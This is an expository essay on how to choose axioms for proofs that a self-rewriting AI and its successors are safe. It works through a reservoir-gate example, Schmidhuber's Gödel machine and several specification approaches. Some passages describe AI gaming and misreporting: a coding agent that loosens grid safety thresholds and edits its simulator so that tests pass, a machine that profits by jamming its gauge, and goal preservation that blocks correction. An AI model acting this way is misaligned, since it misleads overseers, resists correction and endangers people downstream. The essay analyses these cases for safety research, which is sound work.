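# Choosing axioms for proofs that an AI system and its successors are safe

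## What a proof of safety establishes

A proof of safety shows, from stated assumptions, that a system will never do something its designers want to rule out. Computer scientists have written such proofs about ordinary programs since the 1960s. A more ambitious proposal would require an AI system that rewrites itself to prove, before each change, that its successor, the program it is about to become, will also behave acceptably. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, describe agents that already write code, revise their prompts and propose changes to their own components, while an automated reviewer decides which changes go in. Today that reviewer may be a test suite or another model. Requiring a proof instead would be far stricter, because a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, not only those somebody thought to test.

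How much hangs on those assumptions is easiest to see in a worked example, which needs some vocabulary from logic first.

### Axioms, theorems and checkers

An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without deriving it. A rule of inference is a fixed pattern for deriving a new statement from earlier ones, and a theorem is any statement that can be derived from the axioms using the rules. Here, a theory is a set of axioms together with its rules of inference. A premise is anything a safety argument assumes without proof, whether an axiom of mathematics or a claim about a computer or the weather.

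David Hilbert gave the standard definition of a formal proof about a century ago. Following Hilbert, *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) defines a proof as a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, "A" and "if A then B". For example, "the water stands at 7.2 or lower" follows from "the gauge reads at most 7" and "if the gauge reads at most 7, the water stands at 7.2 or lower". A reader can verify that step without knowing what a gauge is. The lists are so long that Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted a paper in this form, but computers can handle them.

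A proof checker is a program that goes down such a list and verifies every line. It can exist because a mechanical procedure must be able to recognise a formal system's axioms and the correct uses of its rules, a requirement given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. In Lean, a widely used proof language, a small core program called the kernel makes the final check. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide to that core, explains that keeping it small lets people use elaborate search tools and convenient notation without trusting the code behind them, because the finished proof ends up in a minimal language that the kernel can verify alone. The same arrangement would let an untrusted AI system supply a proof. However, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish only that a statement has a proof, not that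 it is the statement somebody intended.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory is worthless for safety because it proves every statement, including both "the wall holds" and "the wall fails". A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since a sound theory must be consistent but a consistent theory may still prove false statements. Similarly, a proof checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs.

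In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems that limit what consistent theories can prove. They apply to any theory whose axioms a program can recognise and which contains a modest amount of whole-number arithmetic, including addition and multiplication. The first theorem is that any such consistent theory has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second, which requires slightly more arithmetic, is that no such consistent theory can prove its own consistency.

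Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency, so one can add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading Gödel's first incompleteness theorem as showing that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense. A statement that one theory cannot prove is provable in another that adopts it as an axiom, and a theory's consistency may have a convincing proof in another theory. But every consistent extension whose axioms a program can recognise still leaves some statements undecided. Gödel's theorems also do not apply to some useful theories. Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication,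 is complete and decidable, so a program can settle every statement in its language. Water levels are real numbers, which makes a reservoir a convenient first example.

### A gate behind a ten-metre wall

Suppose a program controls the gate of a reservoir behind a wall 10 m high. Its specification, the formal statement of what it must do or never do, is that the true water level never exceeds 10 m. The safety argument has these premises:

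- The program reads the level once an hour, and each reading is within 0.2 m of the true level.
- Water flows in at a rate of at most 2 m of level an hour.
- An open gate drains 3 m an hour.
- If the reading exceeds 7 m, the program opens the gate until the next reading. Otherwise it keeps the gate shut. The gate obeys at once.
- When the program starts, the level is at most 9.2 m.

Nobody can check every hour individually, because there is no last hour. The standard technique is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. Hoare made this a formal rule for loops in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). If an assertion is true before the loop starts, and each pass leaves it true, it is still true after any number of passes. His example was a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, where r is what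 remains and q is the number of subtractions so far. When the program divides 17 by 5, the pair (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3). The invariant is r + 5q = 17, which is true of all four pairs.

Hoare's rule describes the result of a program that eventually stops. A gate controller should never stop, so the question becomes which states it can reach. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) gives the exact form. A safety problem consists of a formula ι for the initial states, a formula τ for the possible steps and a formula β for the bad states. A property φ proves the system safe if it meets three conditions:

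- ι ⇒ φ: the property holds in every initial state.
- φ ∧ τ ⇒ φ′: if it holds before a step, it holds after the step (the dash marks the later state).
- φ ⇒ ¬β: no state with the property is bad.

For the reservoir, let φ be "the true level is at most 9.2 m". By the last premise, φ holds at the start. Take any hour that begins with the level at or below 9.2 m. If the reading is at most 7 m, the true level is at most 7.2 m, and with the gate shut it rises by at most 2 m, to 9.2 m. If the reading exceeds 7 m, the gate is open and drains water faster than any permitted inflow can replace it, so the level falls. In both cases the level stays at or below 9.2 m throughout the hour, so the water never tops the 10 m wall.

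The inflow premise has to limit the rate at every moment, not just the hourly total. If 2 m could arrive in the first five minutes of an hour, an open gate would have drained only 0.25 m by then, and the second case would fail.

If a proof follows the system minute by minute, it needs a stronger property than "at most 9.2 m". Suppose the gate is shut, the level is 9.1 m and the next reading is half an hour away. This state satisfies the bound, but the level could exceed it within a few minutes. The program never gets into that state, but the bound alone doesn't exclude it. The proof can instead show that the level is at most 7.2 m plus 2 m for every hour since the last reading while the gate is shut, and at most 9.2 m while it is open. If this holds at one minute, it holds at the next, and the simpler bound follows from it. Such strengthening is routine. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding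 and Exploration* (2026) notes that the invariant is usually stronger than the safety property, and that existing tools have largely automated the search for it, leaving programmers to write the proof that it holds.

### A valid proof and a flooded valley

One day the true level is 7.2 m at noon. The gauge reads 7.0 m, within its tolerance, and the gate stays shut. A storm then brings 3 m of water in an hour, raising the level to 10.2 m, 0.2 m more than the wall can hold.

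The proof is still valid, and a proof checker would still accept it. The false premise was the limit of 2 m an hour on inflow. The five premises are consistent, since all of them could hold in a milder climate, but they were unsound as a description of that valley, and checking the derivation could not have revealed this. The program also followed its rule correctly when it compared 7.0 with 7 and left the gate alone. Hoare hoped that proofs covering program, compiler and hardware would let people predict a program's results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", but a reservoir's safety also depends on the rain.

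The algebra does at least show that, with the gate shut at 7.2 m, the wall holds as long as the inflow is at most 2.8 m an hour. An engineer can then ask a hydrologist whether rain could push the inflow above that figure. People disagree about how well evidence can support such premises, especially for systems more complex than a reservoir.

Real flood defences show the same dependence. The Maeslant Barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges, closes automatically when the water passes a set threshold. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of the software that floats, sinks and docks the barrier's walls. The model has about 5 × 10¹⁴ states, and a program checked 40 properties of it. Thirty-six held immediately. Of the other four, some held only after changes to the model or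 the requirement, and one turned out to be fundamentally wrong. The work also exposed a flaw in the authoritative design document, under which more pumps can run during a malfunction than the electricity budget allows. Finding such flaws improves safety, but the verification covers only a model in which water levels take a few representative values, one number replaces the data of many sensors, and some combinations of failed pumps and valves never occur.

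Premises can also go wrong less dramatically, by including what was supposed to be proved. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for two connected water tanks. Its safety proof, written in the proof checker Isabelle, has the same structure as the reservoir's. It shows that one cycle of sampling, control and flow keeps the water levels within their limits, then extends this to any number of cycles by induction. ChatGPT proposed many of the proofs. When the developers later compared the finished work with their first outline, they found material changes in 16 of the outline's 100 declarations. The main theorem now assumed three of the four requirements it was meant to derive. Another change turned "below capacity" into "at or below capacity", which removed the margin for error at the top of the tank. Isabelle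 had accepted all of these changes, and correctly, because a requirement follows trivially once it is assumed.

### Successors with a rule, and successors that reason

If the program can propose replacements for itself, it might suggest a successor that opens the gate at 7.5 m, since a higher threshold would store more water. The same argument applies with one number changed. If the gate is shut, the true level is at most 7.7 m, an hour's inflow raises it to at most 9.7 m, and the wall holds. The handover is also safe, because the old program guarantees a level of at most 9.2 m at the switch, which is within the new program's bound.

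A threshold of 8 m fails. The gauge can read 8.0 m when the water stands at 8.2 m, and a further rise of 2 m brings it to 10.2 m. The premises allow this to happen, so no sound reasoning from them could show that the successor is safe. Proving safety at this threshold would require a better gauge or a tighter limit on inflow.

In general, a threshold of T metres gives a highest level of T + 2.2 m, so a threshold is safe exactly when it is at most 7.8 m. More complicated rules need more algebra, but much of it is mechanical. Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn (2025), in *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata*, treat a tank that starts draining as soon as the water reaches an alarm level. They use the decidability of real arithmetic to compute the weakest conditions on the inflow and outflow rates that make "the level is at most the overflow level" an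 invariant. If the alarm level is no higher than the overflow level, the outflow rate must be at least the inflow rate.

Moser and colleagues call a reviewer of successors sound if every change it approves is a real improvement, and complete if it approves every real improvement. If the standard is safety instead of improvement, the rule "accept any threshold up to 7.8 m" is both sound and complete. But they prove that no reviewer that always reaches a decision can be both over arbitrary programs.

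All the successors so far have a fixed rule that their predecessor can check directly. A successor could instead have no threshold and use a theorem prover, opening or shutting the gate only after proving that the action will keep the water below the top of the wall. It might also take account of forecasts or the needs of a town downstream. The old program can't check this successor's decisions in advance, because they depend on proofs that the successor hasn't found yet and that the old program might never find. A successor would add little if the old program could find all these proofs itself. The old program can establish only that the successor will act on what it proves. To conclude that the actions will be safe, it also needs the principle that whatever the successor proves about safety is true.

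*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) treats approving a single action as easier than giving a second agent general permission to act. Approving one action requires an agent to endorse only one judgement, whereas giving general permission requires it to affirm in advance that every judgement the second agent might make is correct. A machine that considers rewriting its own source code faces the same requirement. The online forum LessWrong defines trust between such agents as a formal proof that any later agent's conclusions will be true. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport report that earlier work on agents that must prove their actions good ran into serious obstacles, which they trace to Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

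One could avoid the problem by forbidding the second agent to act, making it a theorem-proving assistant. At the reservoir, the new program would submit a proof for each movement of the gate, and the old program would check the proof and move the gate itself. This is workable, but the old program then remains in control permanently, and no successor may rewrite the parts of it that check proofs.

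The mathematics also changes, because Gödel's theorems apply to reasoning about what a theorem prover will prove but did not apply to the inequalities about water. A claim about what a theorem prover will prove is a claim about finite strings of symbols, and a theory that can reason about such strings in general contains as much whole-number arithmetic as Gödel's theorems require.

The two questions are therefore which axioms let a program prove in advance that a successor acting on its own proofs will be safe, and what such a proof, once a checker has accepted it, implies about the water behind the actual wall.

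## The premises a self-modifying system needs

The reservoir program needed five premises, but a program that may rewrite any part of itself needs many more, because its proofs must cover the computer it runs on, its own code and the value of whatever it might do next. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) was the fullest early attempt to write these premises down.

A Gödel machine is a program with two parts that share the computer's time. A problem solver interacts with the outside world, and can start out as any existing algorithm. A proof searcher looks for a better version of the whole program, itself included, together with a proof that adopting it would increase expected utility. When it finds both, it runs the replacement, which can overwrite the solver, the searcher and the axioms. The machine is designed for performance rather than safety, so its designers have to write any safety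 requirement into the utility function, the formula that ranks possible futures.

### Six groups of axioms

Schmidhuber sorts the initial axioms into six groups. The reservoir example can show what each group contributes. The solver is the reservoir's controller with its 7 m threshold, and the searcher looks for something better.

Hardware axioms describe how the computer's memory changes from one cycle to the next. The 2003 example concerns the instruction pointer, a number that marks the program's current place. Unless there is a jump or an overflow, it goes up by 64 each cycle. The journal version, *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), has it go up by 1. Either could be right for some machine, so people who know the particular machine have to supply the description. Suppose the axioms describe 16-bit memory cells, but the real cells have 8 bits and can't hold a number above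 255. A successor that stores the gauge reading in centimetres would record 7.10 m as 198 (710 − 2 × 256). No stored reading could exceed 700, so the gate would never open, despite a valid proof that it opens above 7 m.

Reward axioms state how much each computation and action subtracts from the total reward, and how much particular inputs change it. In the 2009 example, the total goes up by 3 whenever two input bits are both 1. The designer chooses these numbers. Because the rewards depend on inputs, they can follow a gauge reading even when it differs from the actual water level. If the designer awards a point for every hour in which the gauge reads below 10 m, a machine whose gauge is stuck at 6 m still earns every point during a flood. A rewrite that led the machine to jam the gauge could then be a provable improvement.

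Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to the machine's outputs. They can be very weak, for example that the inputs follow some unknown but computable probability distribution, or strong enough to fix every future input. The designer bases them on whatever people know about the setting. The 2 m limit on inflow is an environment axiom, and a Gödel machine would make an error in it more dangerous. It could use that limit to prove that raising the threshold to 7.8 m would store more water without ever letting the water top the wall. This would reduce the inflow the system can cope with in an hour from 2.8 m, which no axiom required, to 2 m. An hour with 2.5 m of inflow, harmless before the rewrite, could now take the water from 8.0 m to 10.5 m. A machine that optimises will tend to use up any safety margin that its axioms don't require.

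Uncertainty axioms are standard textbook mathematics: arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics and rules for handling strings of symbols. They let the machine derive, for example, that at some moment in the next 15,597 cycles a certain input will have a probability above 0.998. Mistakes in these axioms are probably rarer, but they can do more damage. Suppose the rule for multiplying probabilities is copied without the condition that the events must be independent. If any given hour has a 1 in 100 chance of heavy rain, the rule gives two such hours in a row a chance of 1 in 10,000. Heavy rain often continues into the next hour, so the real figure might be 1 in 200. If the machine applies the rule to the same hour twice, it gets 1/100 = 1/10,000. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, so the whole theory becomes worthless.

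Initial state axioms record what the memory contains at the start, for example that bits 7 to 9 are 010. The program can supply these itself, because it can include a routine that prints its own text and so contain a full description of itself without circularity. Schmidhuber doesn't require a complete description, since many theorems about the machine won't need one. If an installer typed in a threshold of 9 m while the axioms record 7 m, the water could reach 11.2 m, but the machine could still prove from its axioms that the current program was safe, and nothing would prompt it to look for a repair.

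Utility axioms combine the rewards into a single number to maximise. A typical choice is the expected total from the present until the end of the machine's life at time T:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the world, r(t) is the reward at time t, and E_μ is the average under a probability distribution μ that the environment axioms allow. The user picks the formula, and could use the worst case instead of the average. Suppose a higher threshold stores extra water worth €1 million a year, but adds a yearly 1 in 100 chance of a flood that would cost €50 million. The expected flood damage is €500,000 a year, so a machine that maximises the average raises the threshold, while one that maximises the worst case can reason just as correctly and leave it alone.

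### From a proof to a switch

The search and the switch work as follows:

1. The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. The suggested initial method gives each a share of the time in proportion to a preset probability, which could be higher for shorter programs.
2. A proof technique puts a candidate replacement in a reserved part of memory and builds a proof line by line. It can add a line in three ways: by copying an axiom, by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or by recording the current contents of some part of memory as a fact.
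3. The technique calls a checking routine, which tests whether the last line is a target theorem. This is a statement that, at a given time t₁ in the near future, switching to the candidate will have higher utility than carrying on.
4. If it is, and t₁ has not yet arrived, the routine changes a single bit, the switchbit, from 0 to 1. It waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to the candidate, which can overwrite everything except what the hardware itself writes, such as the clock and the inputs.

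In symbols, the target theorem is:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The two sides differ in one bit. The machine only has to show which side is larger, without calculating either. It might show that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the brief time the change takes. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine that has to avoid hunger and finds its fridge empty at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The machine does better to leave at once by a mediocre route than to stay in and work out a perfect one.

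Recording memory as fact lets the machine learn from its sensors, but can also introduce a contradiction. Suppose the gauge reads 7.0 m at noon and the gate stays shut. According to the premises, the true level is at most 7.2 m at noon and 9.2 m at one o'clock, so the gauge can read at most 9.4 m at one o'clock. If 2.5 m of water flows in and the gauge reads 9.7 m, the wall has held, but the machine's theory is now inconsistent. The machine can therefore prove any statement, including a target theorem for a program that keeps the gate shut for ever. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic predictions avoid some of these problems, because an event with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 can happen without contradicting the prediction. Probabilities may also be the most realistic way to describe the hardware, since every physical computer makes errors.

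### What the optimality theorem proves

The stated conditions of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem are that a formula can express the utility function and that the theory is consistent. Under these conditions, whenever the machine switches to a replacement after proving a target theorem, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce some other replacement.

The proof relies on the fact that the machine continues to search if it leaves the switchbit at 0. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore already includes every replacement that the searcher would go on to find, and the time needed to find them. If it were worth waiting for a better replacement, the machine could not have proved the inequality. A relaxed version of the theorem replaces > with ≥, so that the machine switches as soon as it can prove that a change will not make things worse.

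The optimality is "global" only relative to what the existing searcher would find in the time left, not to all possible programs. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever switch. Schmidhuber accepts that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove a target theorem.

Consistency also seems too weak. The reservoir's premises were consistent, yet they wrongly implied that a threshold of 7.8 m was safe. The argument needs soundness, at least for target theorems, meaning that any target theorem the machine proves must be true of the actual computer and valley. If the axioms are only consistent, the switch is optimal in a world that fits them, but the actual world may not fit them.

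In Schmidhuber's design, the utility of switching to a new program includes everything that happens after the switch. If the new program would later rewrite itself into something harmful, the harm would lower the left-hand side of the inequality, so a proof that switching is better must already account for it. One proof is therefore meant to cover the first rewrite and the whole chain of later versions, without a second level of proofs about the searcher and a third level about the second. The same reasoning applies to changes in the utility function. The machine evaluates any replacement by the old function, so it gains nothing by adopting one that assigns huge imaginary rewards. The requirement for proofs is not protected in this way, and the machine may delete its proof searcher if repeating one simple action forever would yield the most utility.

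This explains well what a target theorem would imply, but it doesn't show that the machine can prove one. If the successor keeps searching for proofs, the machine again needs the principle that whatever the successor proves is true. None of the six groups includes this principle, and adding it leads to the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for a system that must prove that its successor's proofs are reliable.

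In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares also found a problem with the other side of the inequality, the value of staying unchanged. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could later prove that any replacement was an improvement, and by luck it might adopt the best one possible. In their model, the machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any action is strictly better than staying as it is. This is hard to reconcile with Schmidhuber's view that simple speed-ups may be easy to justify.

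### How much of it anyone built

Work on implementing a Gödel machine had begun by 2011, when Steunebrink and Schmidhuber presented *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* at a conference. Steunebrink called the implementation ongoing work in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The finished part was self-inspection. Steunebrink had written a programming system called Sleight, in which running code can read and change its own source, its variables and its list of unfinished calls. Sleight divides the work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gave about 50 million opportunities for self-inspection a second on an ordinary desktop computer. A process could break itself but could not crash the virtual machine running it.

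The proofs were much further off. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules for what each Sleight instruction does in a form that a program inside Sleight could reason about. Schmidhuber lets unchangeable software stand in for hardware, so these rules amount to the hardware axioms, arguably the easiest of the six groups to get right. Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible further obstacle. It was also unclear how existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that had limited resources and contained the prover itself. Asked about stable self-modification, Steunebrink was "not too optimistic" about programming an ultimate algorithm and then sitting back. Steunebrink thought people might have to raise AI systems more as parents raise children, with tests and corrections along the way.

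Nobody appears to have published a Gödel machine that rewrote itself after proving a target theorem about its own future. Some later designs keep the name but drop the proofs. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), for example, accepts statistical evidence of improvement instead. Other work still uses the original optimality guarantee. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a self-improvement scheme as equivalent to the Gödel machine so that the guarantee carries over to it. The conditions of the guarantee would then apply to the scheme as well.

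### Six premises to fill in

Schmidhuber's groups cover a lot, but they are not the most convenient list for a safety argument. Rewards and utility both define success, and the hardware and initial state axioms both describe the computer. No group covers the reliability of the successor's reasoning, which Fallenstein and Soares separate from their assumptions about the environment because it concerns the theories that the two programs use. The proof checker has no group either. Schmidhuber writes that the built-in instructions make it impossible to add an incorrect line to a proof, but this is true only if the code for those instructions works, and a replacement may overwrite that code.

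| Premise | In the Gödel machine | At the reservoir | Proved, tested or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Uncertainty axioms | Arithmetic and the algebra of water levels | Assumed. A proof of consistency in another theory relies on that theory. |
| Definition of success | Reward and utility axioms | The true level never exceeds 10 m | Chosen. People can test it on examples, but can't prove that it captures what they want. |
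| Successor's reasoning | No axiom | Whatever the new controller proves about the water is true | Provable for some successors that use a weaker theory. Otherwise assumed. |
| Checker | No axiom, only code | No invalid proof about the gate gets through | Provable from a model of the computer. Testable with faulty proofs. |
| Computer | Hardware and initial state axioms | Memory cells have 16 bits, and the stored threshold is 7 m | Software is provable from a model of the chip. The chip is testable. That it will go on working is assumed. |
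| Environment | Environment axioms | Inflow is at most 2 m an hour, and the gauge is accurate to 0.2 m | Testable against past records. Assumed for the future. |

The proof of any premise marked "provable" in the table relies on premises in other rows. A proof that the checker works relies on the model of the computer, and all the proofs rely on the logic. Tests can refute a premise more easily than they can establish it. One hour with 2.5 m of inflow would refute the 2 m limit, but fifty years without such an hour wouldn't establish it.

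Unlike with the other premises, measuring the water can't show that the definition of success is false. If the controller holds the level at 9.9 m all summer and floods a campsite on the shore that nobody had thought to mention, it has fully met the specification without doing what the people who wrote it wanted.

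## Stating what the successor must be proved to do

Before a program can prove that its successor is safe, designers must write "safe" as a predicate, a formula that is true or false of any given successor. They have at least four candidates: a bound on quantities that instruments can measure, a utility function over a model of the world, deference to named people, and the criterion the old program already used.

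### Bounds on measurable quantities

The reservoir's specification, that the true water level never exceeds 10 m, is a bound, the easiest kind of specification to formalise. The designer names a quantity, a limit, and where and when the limit applies, then adds a premise about how well the instruments track the quantity. Engineers have long worked this way. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) describe how system safety has for decades tried to reduce the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level. They also report growing pressure to widen that aim for AI to cover harms such as the reinforcement of systemic injustice, which no existing instrument measures.

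A system can satisfy a bound and still cause harm that the bound doesn't cover. For example, a controller that always keeps the gate open satisfies the 10 m limit but leaves the town downstream with no reserve for the summer. A bound on an instrument's reading is riskier still, because a system can change the reading without changing the thing it measures. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

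### Utility functions over a world model

Unlike a bound, a utility function can weigh the town's water against the risk of a flood. The designer has to formalise the outcomes, how actions lead to them and how each is scored. An omission can do more damage here than in a bound, because a capable successor searches for the outcome with the highest score, which may be one the designer never considered.

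Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a designer would have to communicate to make such a function safe. Let r* be the designer's true preferences and r̂ the function the agent actually maximises. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is roughly the number of bits about r* that the designer must convey. Their theorem is:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ v)

V† is the lowest average true score that counts as safe. The number v is slightly above the average true score from maximising a function chosen without knowledge of the designer's preferences. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it aimed for it.

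In the paper's simplest model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and v can be the share of outcomes that are safe. If that share is 1 in 100 and the designer wants a safe result 90% of the time, D is about 5.5 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer has to convey at least 5.5 million bits. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the designer has to list enough of them that the agent can probably reach at least one.

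Those 5.5 million bits are about 0.7 megabytes, less than many phone photographs, so the theorem is alarming only for some values of its inputs. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. The proof also assumes that the scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning that flooding one village is bad would not help the agent judge flooding the next. A second theorem lets outcomes within a group share a score but still assumes that the groups are independent. Human preferences have far more pattern than that, so the result is better evidence about agents that generalise poorly than about how many bits a real system would need.

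Another of their results, which matters more for self-modification, is that under a mild condition, even a function that conveys very little about the designer's preferences can do some good, provided that limits on the agent keep it from optimising too hard. The same function may therefore be useful in a program and dangerous in its more capable successor.

### Deference to named people

A designer who can't define good outcomes might instead require that the successor move the gate only with the duty engineer's approval. This needs formal definitions of the engineer and of approval. The obvious choice is a digital signature made with a particular key, but then a signature made by someone who stole the key would also count as approval. A stricter formula could require that the engineer understood the consequences and that the successor didn't obtain the signature by showing only the reassuring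 forecasts, but "understood" and "reassuring" are about as hard to formalise as "harm".

The specification must also cover what the successor does when the water is rising at night and no engineer answers the phone. Its default behavior has to be safe, so the designer again needs a definition of safety. An engineer who does answer may still give a bad order, and a proof that the successor obeys doesn't rule that out. Marklund and colleagues mention a related approach, in which the agent keeps learning people's preferences while it operates, as one candidate for reducing risk without limiting capability.

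### Keeping the predecessor's criterion

The fourth candidate requirement is that the successor have the same goal as the program it replaces. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does something close to this by evaluating every replacement with its old utility function. If the goal is text, a checker can compare the two copies character by character. If each version also imposes this requirement on its successor, the goal is an invariant.

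That proof establishes only that the goal stays the same. Suppose the first program's goal was to keep the gauge reading below 10 m. Its hundredth successor has the same goal, and a gauge stuck at 6 m still meets it. Proofs about successors don't show whether the goal was a good one. Strict preservation can make matters worse. If the engineers find out in the second summer that the controller has been flooding a campsite, a system that accepts only successors with an unchanged goal will reject a version with a corrected goal. The designer could allow amendments signed by named people, but would then have to solve the problems of deference as well.

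### When the successor has a better model of the world

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to the objects or states in its model of the world, its ontology. If the agent adopts a better model that lacks those objects or states, its goal may no longer be well defined, even though the goal hasn't changed. For example, a designer might tell an agent to hold a region at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

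De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model O₁ into states of the old model O₀, on which the agent's utility function U is defined. A map φ takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a probability distribution over several, and the agent can then give a new state s the utility U(φ(s)). To find φ, a program adjusts it together with a second map in the opposite direction, minimising the total discrepancy between the two models' predictions. The program translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the direct prediction. It compares predicted sensor readings in a similar way.

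De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one, and split the middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other cell had 0, as most people would expect.

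De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. It also works only for models with finitely many states, and only if the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. A deeper problem is that two models can make closely matching predictions without determining what the designer wanted. For example, the old right-hand end may have mattered to the designer because it was three steps from a door on the left. The right place to stand in the longer corridor would then be one step short of the end, but nobody could tell that from the two models.

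The reservoir has the same problem. In the old program's model, the water level is a single number. In a successor that models fluids properly, wind can tilt the water surface, so the height varies from point to point. If the successor translates "level" as the average height, the average can be 9.9 m while the wind piles the water up to 10.2 m at the wall, so the translated specification holds even though the valley floods. Translating "level" as the greatest height along the wall prevents this flood. The proof needs a premise that connects the two models, and somebody who knows what the limit is for has to choose it.

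A designer could avoid the translation by defining the goal only in terms of sensor inputs, which can stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about the outside world, and an agent may tamper with a signal that is only a proxy for that world.

### Is every specification of harm incomplete?

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification can ever fully capture harm. The argument treats harm as a random variable O and the system's specification as a variable I. The entropy H(O) is the amount of uncertainty about O, in bits, and the mutual information I(O; I) is the amount of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's claim is that whenever H(O) > 0,

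I(O; I) < H(O)

Young derives this from two assumptions. The first is that something outside the system determines what counts as harm. The second is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Young concludes that the gap remains no matter how good the learning algorithm is or how much data it has.

But the data processing inequality gives only "at most", and the claim needs "less than". By definition, I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I), where H(O | I) is the uncertainty about O that remains once the specification I is known. The strict inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty remains. Suppose O is the result of a fair coin toss outside the system, and I is an accurate record of it. The result is external and has an entropy of 1 bit, but the record contains the whole bit, so I(O; I) equals H(O). To exclude such cases, Young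 would have to assume that no specification of harm can settle every case, which is the conclusion to be proved.

For some concepts that assumption is reasonable. Suppose three assessors in ten would call flooding an empty campsite harmful, and O is the verdict of one assessor picked at random. No rule written in advance can reliably predict the verdict, and about 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain. This gap comes from disagreement between people, which researchers can measure. Young proposes large studies of how far people disagree about ethical cases.

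A safety proof can also use an incomplete specification. Every action the specification permits must be harmless, but it can forbid some harmless actions too. If high water does no harm below 9 m, a rule that forbids anything above 8 m permits only safe levels, but it wastes storage by also forbidding the harmless levels between 8 m and 9 m. For a vague concept in an open-ended setting, a rule this cautious could forbid almost everything the system might do. Young's own alternative is to build physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach into the hardware, so that they hold whatever the software does. Somebody still has to decide which measurable quantities to limit and where to set the limits.

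### Formal statements that miss their intent in mathematics

Formal statements often differ from what people intended, even in mathematics, where precise definitions should make it easiest to say exactly what one means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 article by the Xena Project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The article's Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

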